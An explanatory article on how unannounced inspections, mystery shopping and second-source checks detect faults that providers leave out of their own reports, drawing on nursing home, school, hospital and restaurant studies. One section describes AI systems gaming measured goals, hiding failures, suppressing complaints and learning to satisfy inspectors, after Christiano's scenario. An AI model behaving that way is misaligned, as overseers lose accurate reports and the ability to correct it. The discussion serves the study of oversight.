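# Unannounced inspections and mystery shopping: how direct human observation of services works, what it detects and whether it can check AI-run services

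## What direct observation adds to a provider's own reports

Most of what a regulator or a head office knows about a service comes from the people who run it. A school keeps its own attendance register, and a care home fills in its own accident forms. In direct observation, somebody visits the place or uses the service and writes down what happened. In an *unannounced inspection*, an official arrives without notice and says who they are. A *mystery shopper*, or tester, uses the service as an ordinary customer would and secretly records the result. Regulators and companies use these methods in restaurant kitchens, nursing homes, shops and banks, usually alongside the provider's own figures. A visit costs much more than a form, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the forms are wrong and whether a visitor would be more accurate.

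### Four kinds of visit

Visits differ in whether the provider knows one is coming and whether the visitor admits to being an inspector. A fire officer who books an appointment with a hotel manager makes an announced, open visit, while a hygiene officer who walks into a restaurant kitchen without warning and shows a badge makes an unannounced, open one. Routine inspections of American nursing homes are also unannounced and open. The law forbids telling a home the date in advance, with a penalty of up to $2,000, according to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site.

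When a supermarket sends an employee to buy groceries from a rival and note how the till staff behave, the visit is unannounced and covert. Commercial mystery shopping is normally announced but still covert. A bank, for example, tells its branch staff that shoppers will visit, but not when they will come or who they will be. MRS (2011), the British professional body for market research, makes this warning compulsory for its members whenever a company has its own staff tested, because it holds that people should consent to research about them. The employer need not tell staff when the check will happen, exactly what it will cover or what type of shopper to expect. If a regulator has not warned the staff, researchers must treat them as they would a competitor's staff, which means they may not record them or collect information about identifiable individuals.

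"Announced" can therefore mean anything from an appointment at a set time to a general notice in the staff handbook that visits may happen, and the amount of notice affects what a visitor sees. An inspector who visits openly can ask staff to unlock the medicine cupboard and can read the residents' files, but everyone in the building knows they are there. A covert visitor is more likely to see ordinary behaviour, but sees only the part of the service that customers see.

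### How a figure reaches the regulator

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, traces a self-reported figure, the rate of falls with major injury among nursing home residents, from start to finish.

When a nursing home resident falls and breaks a hip, the home's own staff fill in a standard assessment form. If the resident goes into hospital, the home must complete a discharge version of the form within 14 days and send it within another 14 to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older, disabled and poor Americans. One item records how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. CMS converts the answers into a percentage for each home and publishes it on Care Compare,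 its website for families choosing a home. The rate for long-stay residents also counts toward the home's rating of one to five stars, and in future years it will affect what Medicare pays.

A nursing home's reported rate of injuries from falls can go wrong at every stage. Nobody may see the fall, or the home may not know how bad the injury was when the resident left, in which case CMS expects it to correct the form later. Staff can leave the item at zero or record a fracture as a minor injury, and they work for the organisation whose rating would suffer. The rate also depends on which residents are counted, and in 2021 HHS OIG raised concerns about homes recording diagnoses that excluded residents from CMS's quality measures. The star rating then combines 15 quality measures with staffing levels and inspection results, which makes a false zero hard to spot. If the original entry is wrong,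 CMS can publish a wrong rate even when everyone after that point acts honestly and calculates correctly.

State inspectors must review the accuracy of a sample of assessments when they visit, as one task among many. CMS has also set up a programme to audit the forms against homes' medical records. The homes keep those records themselves, so an audit should catch a fall that a nurse noted in the chart and left off the form, but it is much less likely to catch one that nobody wrote down.

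State agencies inspect each nursing home about once a year on behalf of CMS, and the inspector writes up what they saw. Under the federal statute, published by the Social Security Administration as *Requirements for, and Assuring Quality of Care in, Skilled Nursing Facilities*, the state must recommend federal action if a fault puts residents in immediate danger, and may do so for lesser faults. The health secretary can then stop payments, install temporary managers or fine the home up to $10,000 for each day of the breach. The home can contest a fine in an informal dispute process, which must produce a written record before the government collects the money. The home also files a plan of correction, and CMS's inspection manual provides for compliance checks and return visits. The public website links to the inspection report and the home's response.

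People can distort inspection findings too. A home can tidy up beforehand if it guesses the date, an inspector can overlook a fault or write it up gently, and a dispute can weaken a finding. But the provider writes the first entry for the fall figure and everyone else works from it, whereas someone outside the organisation writes the first entry in an inspection and the provider's objections are recorded beside it. Enforcement still relies a little on self-reporting, because the secretary may cut a fine by up to half if the home reports the fault itself and corrects it promptly, though not if the fault caused widespread harm or a death.

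### Reports checked against a second source

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) needed a source that nursing homes did not control to count the falls they had left off their own forms. HHS OIG (2026) said in slides from January 2026 that it chose falls because hospitals bill Medicare for treating them, so investigators can check the homes' forms against the bills. The team used diagnosis codes in hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 to identify falls that had caused fractures, dislocations, serious head injuries or bleeding around the brain. They matched each patient to a nursing home discharge dated within a day of the hospital admission and checked whether the home's form mentioned a fall with major injury. Of 42,236 such falls, 18,369 (43 percent) were missing from the forms.

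Which homes leave out falls matters more to a family than the total left out. Homes with the lowest published fall rates, 2 percent or less, had left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the claims. Homes with the highest published rates, 5 percent or more, had left out about a third. One large home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported 3. Care Compare showed it with five stars and listed its fall rate as 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent. HHS OIG concluded that a low published rate probably reflects missing reports more than safe care. Part of this pattern would appear even if homes left out falls at random, because those that happened to leave out more would have lower published rates, but a low rate is a poor guide for families either way.

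The study's overall omission rate overstates the gap in the data behind the star rating, which covers only residents who had stayed more than 100 days. Homes failed to report 27 percent of falls among these residents, compared with 54 percent among those with shorter stays. The investigators looked only at falls that led to a hospital stay under Medicare, so they could not say what the published rates should have been. They also did not establish why homes failed to report falls. For-profit homes did worse than government-owned ones (45 percent against 33), which could reflect incentives, but the range between states was much wider, from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, and differences in training could explain that just as easily. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls With Major Injury*, from 2023, found a slightly larger gap among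 home health agencies. CMS accepted the 2025 study's recommendations and is working on a measure that adds hospital claims to the homes' forms, but in September 2026 the inspector general still listed both recommendations as unimplemented.

Hospital billing records, rather than inspectors' observations, provided the check on these falls, and the hospitals had no stake in a nursing home's rating. When a teacher misses class, there is usually no comparable independent record, so someone has to visit the classroom to check.

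Nazmul Chaudhury, Jeffrey Hammer, Michael Kremer, Karthik Muralidharan and Halsey Rogers measured teacher absence on a large scale through surprise visits, in a study published in 2006. *No More Cutting Class?*, a World Bank review by Rogers and Emiliana Vegas (2009), describes the method. In 2002 and 2003, survey teams made unannounced visits to nationally representative random samples of primary schools in six countries and counted the teachers. A teacher counted as absent only if scheduled to teach at that moment. A teacher drinking tea in the building counted as present, so the figures understate how much teaching was lost. On average, 19 percent of teachers were absent, ranging from 11 percent in Peru to 27 percent in Uganda. The rate in India was 25 percent, ranging from 15 percent in Maharashtra to 42 percent in Jharkhand.

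Two comparisons in the review show how much of this absence the official records caught. In Ecuador, head teachers had reported more than a quarter of the absent teachers as present. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, official records showed 18 percent absence on the day before the researchers' visits, and the researchers counted 25 percent the next day. If attendance was about the same on both days, the registers missed roughly 28 percent of absences, close to the share in Ecuador. The Andhra Pradesh figures are weaker evidence than the six-country survey because one of the researchers gave them to Rogers and Vegas in a personal communication and the two counts are from different days.

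An attendance register can be wrong even if the head teacher is honest. Rogers and Vegas point out that a teacher may arrive, sign in and leave early for a family emergency. They also argue that registers are likely to be least accurate where absence is highest, because if nobody holds teachers to account for turning up, nobody is likely to hold the head teacher to account for the register. Self-reports may therefore be a poor guide to where to send inspectors.

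Surprise visits suited the schools because anyone who arrives during lessons can see that a teacher is missing, and absence was common enough for a single round of visits to measure it. They would not have been suited to detecting falls in the nursing homes, because a fall takes a second and an inspector who comes once a year will almost never be in the room. Even in the schools, one visit measured absence across the system much better than it measured any one teacher's attendance, since that teacher might have been ill that day. To judge individual teachers, the researchers would have had to return very often.

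### Detection rate, false alarm rate and coverage

The *detection rate* of a check is the share of existing faults that it finds. Measuring it requires independent knowledge of the faults, such as the hospital claims in the study on falls. If we take those claims as the truth, the homes' own forms had a detection rate of about 57 percent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the check wrongly marks as faulty. The school survey used its timetable rule to avoid false alarms from counting teachers as absent when they had no lesson at that hour. *Coverage* is the share of sites, or of customer interactions, that somebody checks in a given period. Self-reports have a large advantage here because they can in principle cover every resident on every day, whereas an annual inspection covers nearly all homes but very few days.

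In an invented example, a city has 1,000 restaurants, 50 of which store meat at unsafe temperatures. Inspectors visit 200 chosen at random, which is a coverage of 20 percent, and can expect to visit 10 unsafe restaurants and 190 safe ones. With a detection rate of 70 percent, they catch 7 of the 10. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, they also wrongly mark 19 of the 190. The city ends up with 26 bad reports, of which 7 are right, and 43 unsafe restaurants that it does not know about. Doubling the number of visits would roughly double both the correct and the mistaken findings. To raise the share of bad reports that are right, the city needs better inspectors or a better way of choosing where to send them.

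### When an AI system runs the service and writes the reports

Measured results differed from real ones long before anyone used AI to produce them. The argument that AI could make this gap much wider goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano separates goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as reducing reported crime, from the harder goals they stand in for, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well on the easily measured goals, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expects it to widen a gap that institutions already have. In one of his examples, law enforcement keeps getting better at lowering complaints and raising people's sense of security, until it does so by hiding its failures and suppressing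 the complaints. He thinks people will cope for a while by noticing such problems and improving the measures, but that this will eventually become too complex for human reasoning.

The essay is a scenario and contains no data, and Christiano writes that none of its concerns are new. The missing falls are compatible with the first step of his argument, since homes had a reason to keep the number low, but nobody has shown that this was why they left falls out. His argument also weakens the case for inspection somewhat, because an inspector's verdict is one more measure, and a system that learns by trial and error could learn to satisfy inspectors.

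AI-run services raise a more immediate question than his long-range scenario. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system both to decide claims and to write the monthly report on how well it decides them. The system misreads a clause about water damage and rejects valid claims. It reads the clause the same way when it compiles the report, so it counts those rejections as correct. The same error can affect both the decisions and the report without any deception, and the report looks best where the system is most consistently wrong. The nursing homes' omissions came to light because hospitals kept separate records. The insurer may have no such records unless somebody creates them, for instance by filing a claim whose right answer a human expert has already worked out. The expert's answer is a source the AI system did not write, though whether such tests work on AI-run services, and how many it would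 take, are separate questions.

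## How notice and predictability change what inspectors see

Providers can sometimes predict an unannounced inspection. If a regulator writes to a hospital in January to say that inspectors will come on 3 March, the hospital has notice of the date and several weeks to prepare. If the regulator keeps the date secret but always returns about a year after its last visit, the hospital can still guess when to start preparing. *Predictability* is how well a provider can guess the timing of an inspection without being told. Even when a visit is a surprise, the inspectors may stay for days, and staff may work more carefully during that time.

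Keeping an inspection date secret removes only the warning that a letter would give. A manager can still estimate when the next inspection is due by counting the weeks since the last one, and a nurse can still wash her hands more often while an inspector is watching. Tip-offs from people who know the date are a separate problem because they involve someone breaking the rules.

### The hazard rate

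Statisticians measure predictability with the *hazard rate*, which here means the chance that the next inspection comes this week, given that it hasn't come already. Suppose a regulator inspects a care home exactly every 52 weeks. The hazard rate is zero for 51 weeks and 100 percent in week 52, so the manager can let standards slip for most of the year without an inspector seeing it. Suppose instead that the regulator draws lots every week, with one chance in 52 of a visit. The home still gets one inspection a year on average, but the hazard rate is about 1.9 percent every week, including the week after an inspection, so the manager can't count on any week being free of inspection.

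Many regulators do something in between. Suppose a regulator picks a week at random from the 41st to the 60th after its last visit. The hazard rate is zero for the first 40 weeks and 5 percent in week 41. If no inspector has come before week 51, ten weeks remain and the rate is 10 percent. In week 60 it reaches 100 percent. Even though the date is random, the manager has 40 weeks with no risk of a visit and then a growing reason to prepare.

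One disadvantage of drawing lots every week is that visits bunch together by chance. About 18 percent of homes would get a second inspection within ten weeks of the first, and about 36 percent would go more than a year without one.

### What nursing homes do between inspections

American nursing homes are inspected about once a year, and federal law allows at most 15 months between inspections. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) measured how easily homes can guess the timing and what they do in the meantime. For a home still waiting for its next inspection, the chance of getting one in a given week stays close to zero for about 35 weeks after the last, then climbs steeply. About 74 percent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the last. The economists found that the time since the last inspection also predicted the next one well for mines, public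 housing, drug factories and New York restaurants.

Inspection reports cannot show how a nursing home is run when no inspector is there, so Gandhi and colleagues used records that cover every week. Nursing homes must submit payroll data showing the hours each care worker worked each day. The researchers used this data for 2017 to 2019 to measure total hours of care per resident, hours worked by registered nurses, weekend hours and several similar quantities. They added the share of residents whom staff did not physically restrain and the share not receiving antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. They combined these measures into a weekly index of effort using factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what related measures have in common. They tracked deaths using Medicare's enrolment files, which include deaths after a resident has left the home.

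The researchers compared each home's effort over the inspection cycle with its own effort in the thirtieth week after an inspection, when another visit is very unlikely. Effort jumps in the week of the inspection. It then falls gradually but stays above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks, during which inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its faults. Effort is flat in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Homes raise their effort more quickly in states with shorter inspection cycles, which is good evidence that they are responding to the risk of inspection rather than to some other yearly event. For-profit homes respond more strongly than non-profit ones.

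Residents' risk of dying within four weeks follows the same pattern and is higher in the middle of the cycle than soon after an inspection or shortly before the next. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality. Outside the inspection week, effort changes over a cycle by only about 0.1 to 0.15 of a standard deviation, which would change mortality by less than 1 percent. That difference is small for any one resident but amounts to a considerable number of deaths across the country. Nearly all of it occurs among people within 90 days of admission, many of whom are recovering from a hospital stay and are at higher risk of dying.

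A home could also produce this pattern by admitting healthier patients when it expects an inspection, or by sending sicker ones elsewhere. To check, the researchers predicted each patient's chance of survival from their age, diagnoses and medical history before admission. The average prediction for a home's residents did not change detectably over the cycle. Survival also followed a similar pattern when they tracked patients for a year, so homes were not just postponing deaths by a few weeks. The extra effort therefore probably kept people alive.

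Nursing homes supply the payroll data themselves, and many serious falls are missing from their assessment forms, which is a reason to doubt other data they supply. But auditors can check the staffing figures against payroll records, and the homes do not write Medicare's death records. An index that used staffing alone was almost identical to the full one, so the results do not depend on how honestly homes report their use of restraints and drugs.

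### What random timing might gain and cost

The homes in the data could all partly guess when inspectors would come, so the data don't directly show what homes would do if inspections came at random. Gandhi and colleagues therefore built a model in which a home decides each week how much effort to make. Effort costs money, and changing it quickly costs more, as when a manager has to find agency nurses at short notice. The home benefits from its effort only when an inspection comes, because inspectors record fewer faults if care was better in the preceding weeks. The researchers set the costs so that homes in the model behaved like real homes under the existing schedule. Then they changed the schedule and calculated how the homes would respond.

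Random timing helps in the model because, in the real data, effort rises considerably when the weekly chance of an inspection goes from zero to a low level, but much less when an already high chance rises further. In an invented example, a home adds no hours of care a day when the weekly chance is zero, 4 hours when it is 2 percent, and 8 hours when it is 10 percent. If the regulator limits inspections to 10 weeks out of 50, with a 10 percent chance in each, the home adds an average of 1.6 hours a day over the 50 weeks. If the regulator spreads the same total chance evenly, at 2 percent a week, the home adds 4 hours a day.

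Inspections also tell the regulator and the public which homes are good, and this knowledge goes out of date as managers leave and staffing changes. Random timing makes that problem worse. A second inspection ten weeks after the first reveals little that is new, while another home may go two years without a visit and keep a rating it no longer deserves. Gandhi and colleagues measured the regulator's information on a scale where 0 percent means knowing nothing about a home's current quality and 100 percent means knowing it exactly. Their simulations gave these results:

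| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's average information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, current number | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing and number | 886 | 56.3% |
| Random, current number | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

Random timing would save about 92 more lives a year than the current schedule, the same gain as from carrying out 10 percent more inspections, but the regulator would lose 2.7 percent of its information. Gandhi and colleagues gave slightly different estimates in the November 2025 version of the paper, where the gain was equal to 12 percent more inspections and the loss was 2.6 percent.

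Random timing loses a larger share of the information if we count only what is new. About 47 of the 56 percentage points come from knowing a home's long-run quality, which the regulator would eventually learn under any schedule. Fewer than 10 points come from learning how the home has changed recently, and random timing loses 1.5 of those, or about a sixth. Even so, Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current schedule. They cite research suggesting that few families choose a different home because of better information, so random timing seems worth the lost information if the model is right.

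The simulated figure of 886 lives depends on more assumptions than the measured pattern in survival. The model assumes that effort affects survival and that managers know the odds of an inspection, though a manager inspected every spring for ten years might take time to notice that the odds had changed. The model also leaves out the benefits of correcting faults and publishing the results, so 886 is probably too low an estimate of inspections' full benefit.

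The researchers conclude that extra inspections would do more good if their timing were random. The paper's results table implies that 25 percent more inspections would save a further 247 lives a year under random timing and 226 under the current schedule. The difference is about 9 percent, although the paper's introduction puts it at 50 percent.

If a state gave each home the same chance of a visit every week, with an average gap of 53 weeks, about 29 percent of the gaps would exceed the legal limit of 15 months. A state could make its timing less regular and still obey the law, but homes would know an inspection was near as the deadline approached, so the change would presumably save fewer than the 92 lives in the model.

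### How staff behave once inspectors arrive

Nursing homes would increase their effort during the inspection week even if inspections were timed at random. Staffing rises on the day the inspectors arrive and stays high for about four days, while the average inspection lasts five. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that homes call in extra people to help the inspectors tour the building and interview residents. Whatever the reason, an inspector who counts the staff on duty will see more than residents usually do.

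Something similar seems to happen in American hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, made its inspections unannounced in 2006. A Harvard-led study compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of patients admitted in inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.22, so the effect could be very small.

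The researchers found no corresponding improvement in infections or the other safety measures they examined. According to *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article for Harvard Medical School, they thought doctors and nurses might be more alert when inspectors are around. If so, an inspector can see a hospital at its best even if no one has prepared for the visit or hidden anything.

*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses restaurant inspections in Las Vegas to study how much staff can change in a short time. The local health district inspects each restaurant without notice at least once a year. A casino or shopping mall may contain many restaurants, and an inspector often does several in one visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but by the time the inspector reaches the fourth, its staff have probably heard. The paper compares the same restaurants on days when they were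 inspected first and days when they were inspected later, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and 2020.

Inspectors in Las Vegas give 5 demerits for a critical violation, meaning one directly related to foodborne illness or injury, and 3 for a major one. Restaurants inspected later in a visit received 5.7 demerits on average. When the same restaurants were inspected first, they received 21 percent more demerits and 31 percent more critical violations. Inspectors therefore recorded about a quarter fewer critical violations when restaurants had a little warning.

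The raw difference in demerits between first and later inspections was 46 percent, and comparing each restaurant with itself gave a much smaller estimate. Makofske also adjusted for the inspector and the time of day, and his tests suggested that inspector fatigue did not explain the result. The effect was concentrated in faults that staff can correct quickly. He found no clear difference in hazards serious enough to close a restaurant at once, which are rare and often can't be fixed in a few hours.

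Correcting a fault because an inspector is coming protects the people who eat at the restaurant that day. But customers also rely on the letter grade on the door on every other day, and a restaurant that had an hour to clean up may get a better grade than it deserves. Makofske adds that this can distort later enforcement, because Las Vegas penalises repeated violations more heavily. A restaurant that inspectors usually visit first could be treated more harshly than a dirtier one they reach later in the same building. He suggests sending several inspectors to large buildings so that they can inspect restaurants at the same time.

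### Trials that compared announced and unannounced visits

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports almost no difference between the faults inspectors found on unannounced and announced visits to Danish public hospitals, although the restaurant results suggest that unannounced visits should reveal many more. The researchers invited all 30 hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones.

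Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. The inspectors visited the announced group on those days, but visited the unannounced group about three months earlier. Pairs of inspectors, each made up of a doctor and a nurse, spent two days checking departments against 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly. In total, they made 16,202 usable assessments.

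The hospitals with unannounced visits fell short of full compliance on 4.0 percent of assessments, compared with 3.5 percent for those with announced visits. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error ran from 2.5 points more non-compliance in the unannounced group to 1.3 points less. The two groups also did not differ significantly on the patient safety standards that a hospital can lose its full accreditation for not meeting.

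With only 23 hospitals, the trial could detect a large effect but not a moderate one. Ehlers and colleagues had planned it expecting unannounced visits to find twice as many faults, and their results rule that out. But an increase of 21 percent, as in Las Vegas, would have raised the figure from 3.5 to only about 4.2 percent, well within the margin of error. Assessments from the same hospital also resembled one another much more than the researchers had expected, so having hundreds per hospital helped less than it would seem.

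The announced group also had little reason to prepare. The results were confidential and did not affect accreditation, so managers had nothing to lose from a bad inspection. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have done nothing to prepare, especially as Danish doctors were already complaining about the time accreditation took. They found no evidence that hospitals had agreed not to prepare, but a manager would not need an agreement to ignore an inspection that had no consequences. The trial may therefore have compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. This seems the most serious objection to it, because surprise can only make a difference if providers would otherwise have prepared.

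Another possibility is that many of the standards were too difficult to meet in a few weeks. A hospital can tidy a storeroom in an afternoon, but changing how departments hand over patients takes longer. The Las Vegas results fit this explanation, since warning mattered most for faults that staff could fix quickly. The explanation is less convincing for standards such as checking a patient's identity, which staff could start following more carefully right away.

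Surprise may also matter less than its supporters believe, at least in hospitals that are already doing well. Both groups met the standards about 96 percent of the time, so neither had much to hide. The trial is reasonable evidence that unannounced visits would not have uncovered many hidden faults in those hospitals. But Danish hospitals are mostly public, and even their normal accreditation carries no formal financial penalty, so the trial is much weaker evidence about an American nursing home whose payments and star rating are at stake.

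Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three relevant earlier studies. Inspectors then visited Dutch nursing homes without notice and again later by appointment. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better understanding of the care residents received. The order of the visits makes the comparison hard to interpret. Homes had time to correct their faults before the announced visit, which would make it look worse at finding them, but inspectors may also have known better where to look by then.

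In contrast, a pilot study of two accreditation programmes in Australia, described by Ehlers and colleagues, indicated that more organisations would fail with only short notice than had failed in their previous inspection. The study compared inspections from different years and did not assign notice at random, so other changes could have contributed to the difference. Australia has nevertheless adopted short notice for all its hospitals after another trial in 2017, as described in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the published plan for a further study. According to that plan, the Danish trial counted faults but did not examine whether unannounced visits change a hospital's attitude to safety over time. The nursing home data suggest that such a change could matter more, since most of the benefit in Gandhi and colleagues' model comes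 from what homes do when nobody is inspecting them.

### The case for making an appointment

The usual practical argument for announced visits is that the right people and documents will be available. An inspector who arrives unannounced may find that the manager is on holiday and nobody else can open the personnel files. Staff may also have to leave patients to answer questions. An appointment lets the provider arrange cover and prepare the records, which also saves the inspector time.

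Inspectors in Denmark did not report any difficulty finding staff or data during unannounced visits, and they said that managers and staff had reacted well. Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced inspections reduced the burden on nursing homes. This makes sense if most of the burden comes from preparation. Hospitals commonly get 6 to 12 months' notice of an accreditation visit, and staff can spend much of that time on paperwork, which may be a greater burden than three days of disruption.

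A better argument for announced visits is that they suit some questions. Klerks and colleagues concluded that they were the best way to assess how a nursing home is organised and whether it has what it needs to provide good care. An inspector who wants to know how the home trains new staff needs to talk to the person responsible, who could not create a working training programme with a month's warning. With the same warning, though, the home could serve hotter food or put more nurses on the night shift for the inspection.

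Preparation can also be useful. If a hospital learns that inspectors will examine how it assesses suicidal patients, and it improves those assessments before they come, patients benefit even though the inspectors find less. *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care*, an exploratory study of six organisations awaiting inspection, suggests that such improvements depend partly on whether leaders get involved. The study had no performance data, so it could not show whether the changes improved care. It also could not show whether they would last, and the nursing homes' declining effort after each inspection is a reason to doubt that they would.

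Regulators can also disclose some details of an inspection and withhold others. A short-notice visit in Australia might come with 48 hours' warning, enough for a manager to change the rota and find the files but not to recruit nurses. The Dutch health inspectorate usually arrives unannounced, but according to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, it sometimes tells providers that it will make visits on a particular subject in the coming months. It also publishes the criteria its inspectors will use. If the subject is X-ray equipment in dental practices, every practice has a reason to check its own, including those the inspectors never visit. The disadvantage is that practices also know when the round is over and that the next one may be about something else.

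## How much inspectors find and how much they miss

Even on an unannounced visit, an inspector can overlook a fault, or see it and leave it out of the report. Inspection reports don't show how often this happens, because they list only the faults that inspectors recorded. If a report on a kitchen lists six faults, the kitchen may have had six or twenty.

This also makes trends hard to interpret. If a city's inspectors record fewer faults than last year, restaurants may have become cleaner or inspectors may have become less thorough. Ignoring false alarms, the share of sites with a recorded fault equals the share that have one multiplied by the detection rate. If 30 percent of kitchens are unsafe and inspectors detect 40 percent of those, they report 12 percent of all kitchens. They also report 12 percent if 15 percent are unsafe and they detect 80 percent of those.

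The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to test inspectors on objects whose faults are already known. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how well inspectors find flaws in power plant welds with ultrasound. They used laboratory tests because nobody knew the true state of the welds in the plants, and flaws there were too rare to give reliable statistics. They also planned to study how the laboratory differed from the field. A health department can't easily set up a restaurant with known faults, so researchers who study ordinary services have instead sent a second team to the same site, asked two inspectors to score the same scene, or used statistics to separate the number of faults from the inspectors' ability to find them.

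### Inspecting the same nursing home twice

A federal team sometimes reinspects an American nursing home after state inspectors have finished, so that CMS can check the state's work. *Nursing Homes* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure. By law the federal team must come within two months, and CMS asks it to come 10 to 30 working days after the state team. It should have about as many people as the state team, and its sample must include at least half of the residents the state team sampled.

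After their inspection, the federal inspectors compare their list of faults with the state's. For each fault the state left out, they decide whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence it had. Some faults will be new, such as those involving a resident who moved in after the state team left.

Federal teams carried out 976 of these re-inspections in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, according to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008). In about 15 percent, they found that the state had missed at least one serious fault, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70 percent, they found that it had missed at least one lesser fault with the potential for more than minimal harm. The missed faults most often concerned poor care, such as failing to prevent pressure sores or to make sure residents ate and drank properly. State teams also sometimes recorded a serious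 fault as a lesser one, and counting those cases raises the 15 percent to about 16.

The 15 percent is a share of all the homes that federal teams re-inspected, including homes with no serious faults to miss, so the detection rate is not 85 percent. For a rough estimate, suppose the re-inspected homes were typical of 2007, when state inspectors cited about one home in five for a serious fault. If all the serious misses were at homes where the state had found nothing serious, then 35 homes in every 100 had a serious fault and the state teams identified 20 of them, or 57 percent. If the misses were all at homes the state had already cited for a different serious fault, the state teams identified every home with a serious fault but left some faults off their lists. The share of such homes that state teams identified is probably somewhere between 57 and 100 percent, before allowing for faults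 that both teams missed.

Federal teams must also miss some faults, which makes the published figures too low. They also visit soon after the state inspectors leave, when homes are still making more effort than usual, as the payroll records showed. On the other hand, the federal inspectors decide whether the state should have found a fault, and they already know that it didn't. CMS does not choose the homes at random, so GAO warns against applying the percentages to all state inspections.

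The differences between states look large but are based on very few visits. In nine states, at least a quarter of re-inspections found a missed serious fault, and in seven states none did. South Dakota had the highest rate in the 2010 update, at 36 percent, or 5 of 14 re-inspections.

The update adds 163 re-inspections from fiscal 2008. State inspectors had missed at least one serious fault in 12.3 percent of them, down from 14.7 percent the year before, but misses at four more homes would have erased the improvement. They had missed at least one lesser fault in 74.8 percent, up from 55.0 percent in 2002. State inspectors may have become worse at finding lesser faults, or federal inspectors may have become better at showing that the state had missed them.

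All these figures are at least 18 years old, so they are weak evidence of how much state teams miss today. CMS has kept the programme. *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes it as CMS's way of verifying state inspections. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reviewed CMS's supervision of the states after finding problems with some states' performance, so concern about state inspections continued long after the GAO figures.

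Federal officials also watched state teams carry out 4,023 inspections between 2002 and 2007. They saw weaknesses in how inspectors investigated problems and how they combined evidence to decide whether there was a fault. Six of the nine states with the most serious misses were rated below the national average on both skills. State inspectors are probably most careful when a federal official is watching, so these visits are better evidence of why inspectors miss faults than of how often they do.

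### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

A second team always sees the site on a different day, when conditions may have changed. If two inspectors walk through a kitchen together, they see the same fridge at the same temperature, so any difference between their reports comes from the inspectors. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, reports a randomised trial of joint inspections with the health department for Seattle and King County, Washington.

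The trial assigned half of the department's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection but scored the violations separately. Although they saw identical conditions, they disagreed about 60 percent of the time.

When two inspectors disagree, one may have missed a real fault or the other may have cited something acceptable, so the 60 percent figure is not the share of faults that inspectors miss. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as one disagreement. If two inspectors differ on one line of a 50-line form, they count as disagreeing when whole forms are compared, even though they agree on 98 percent of the lines.

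Inspectors can also see the same thing and judge it differently. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food safety programme, describe two Seattle inspectors who saw a restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and could not agree whether to cite it. The model food code that American health departments draw on is nearly 800 pages long, so experienced inspectors could easily have different ideas of what it requires.

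The department used the disagreements to decide what to cover in weekly training sessions. Ho then compared the two halves of the staff using more than 28,000 inspections they had carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17 to 19 percent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent.

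The trial assigned inspectors at random, so differences in restaurants' cleanliness probably don't explain the increase in citations. If the extra citations were correct, inspectors without peer review recorded only about 85 percent of the faults that peer-reviewed inspectors would have recorded in the same restaurants. Their true detection rate would be lower still, because the peer-reviewed inspectors presumably missed some faults too.

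The differences between inspectors can be larger than the differences between the places they inspect. New York City assigned inspectors to restaurants at random, yet a 2009 audit cited by Ho found that some gave an average of 15 violation points and others 50, at a time when 28 points counted as a failure. A later study of more than 120,000 inspections in the city found that a restaurant's score on one routine visit barely predicted its score on the next.

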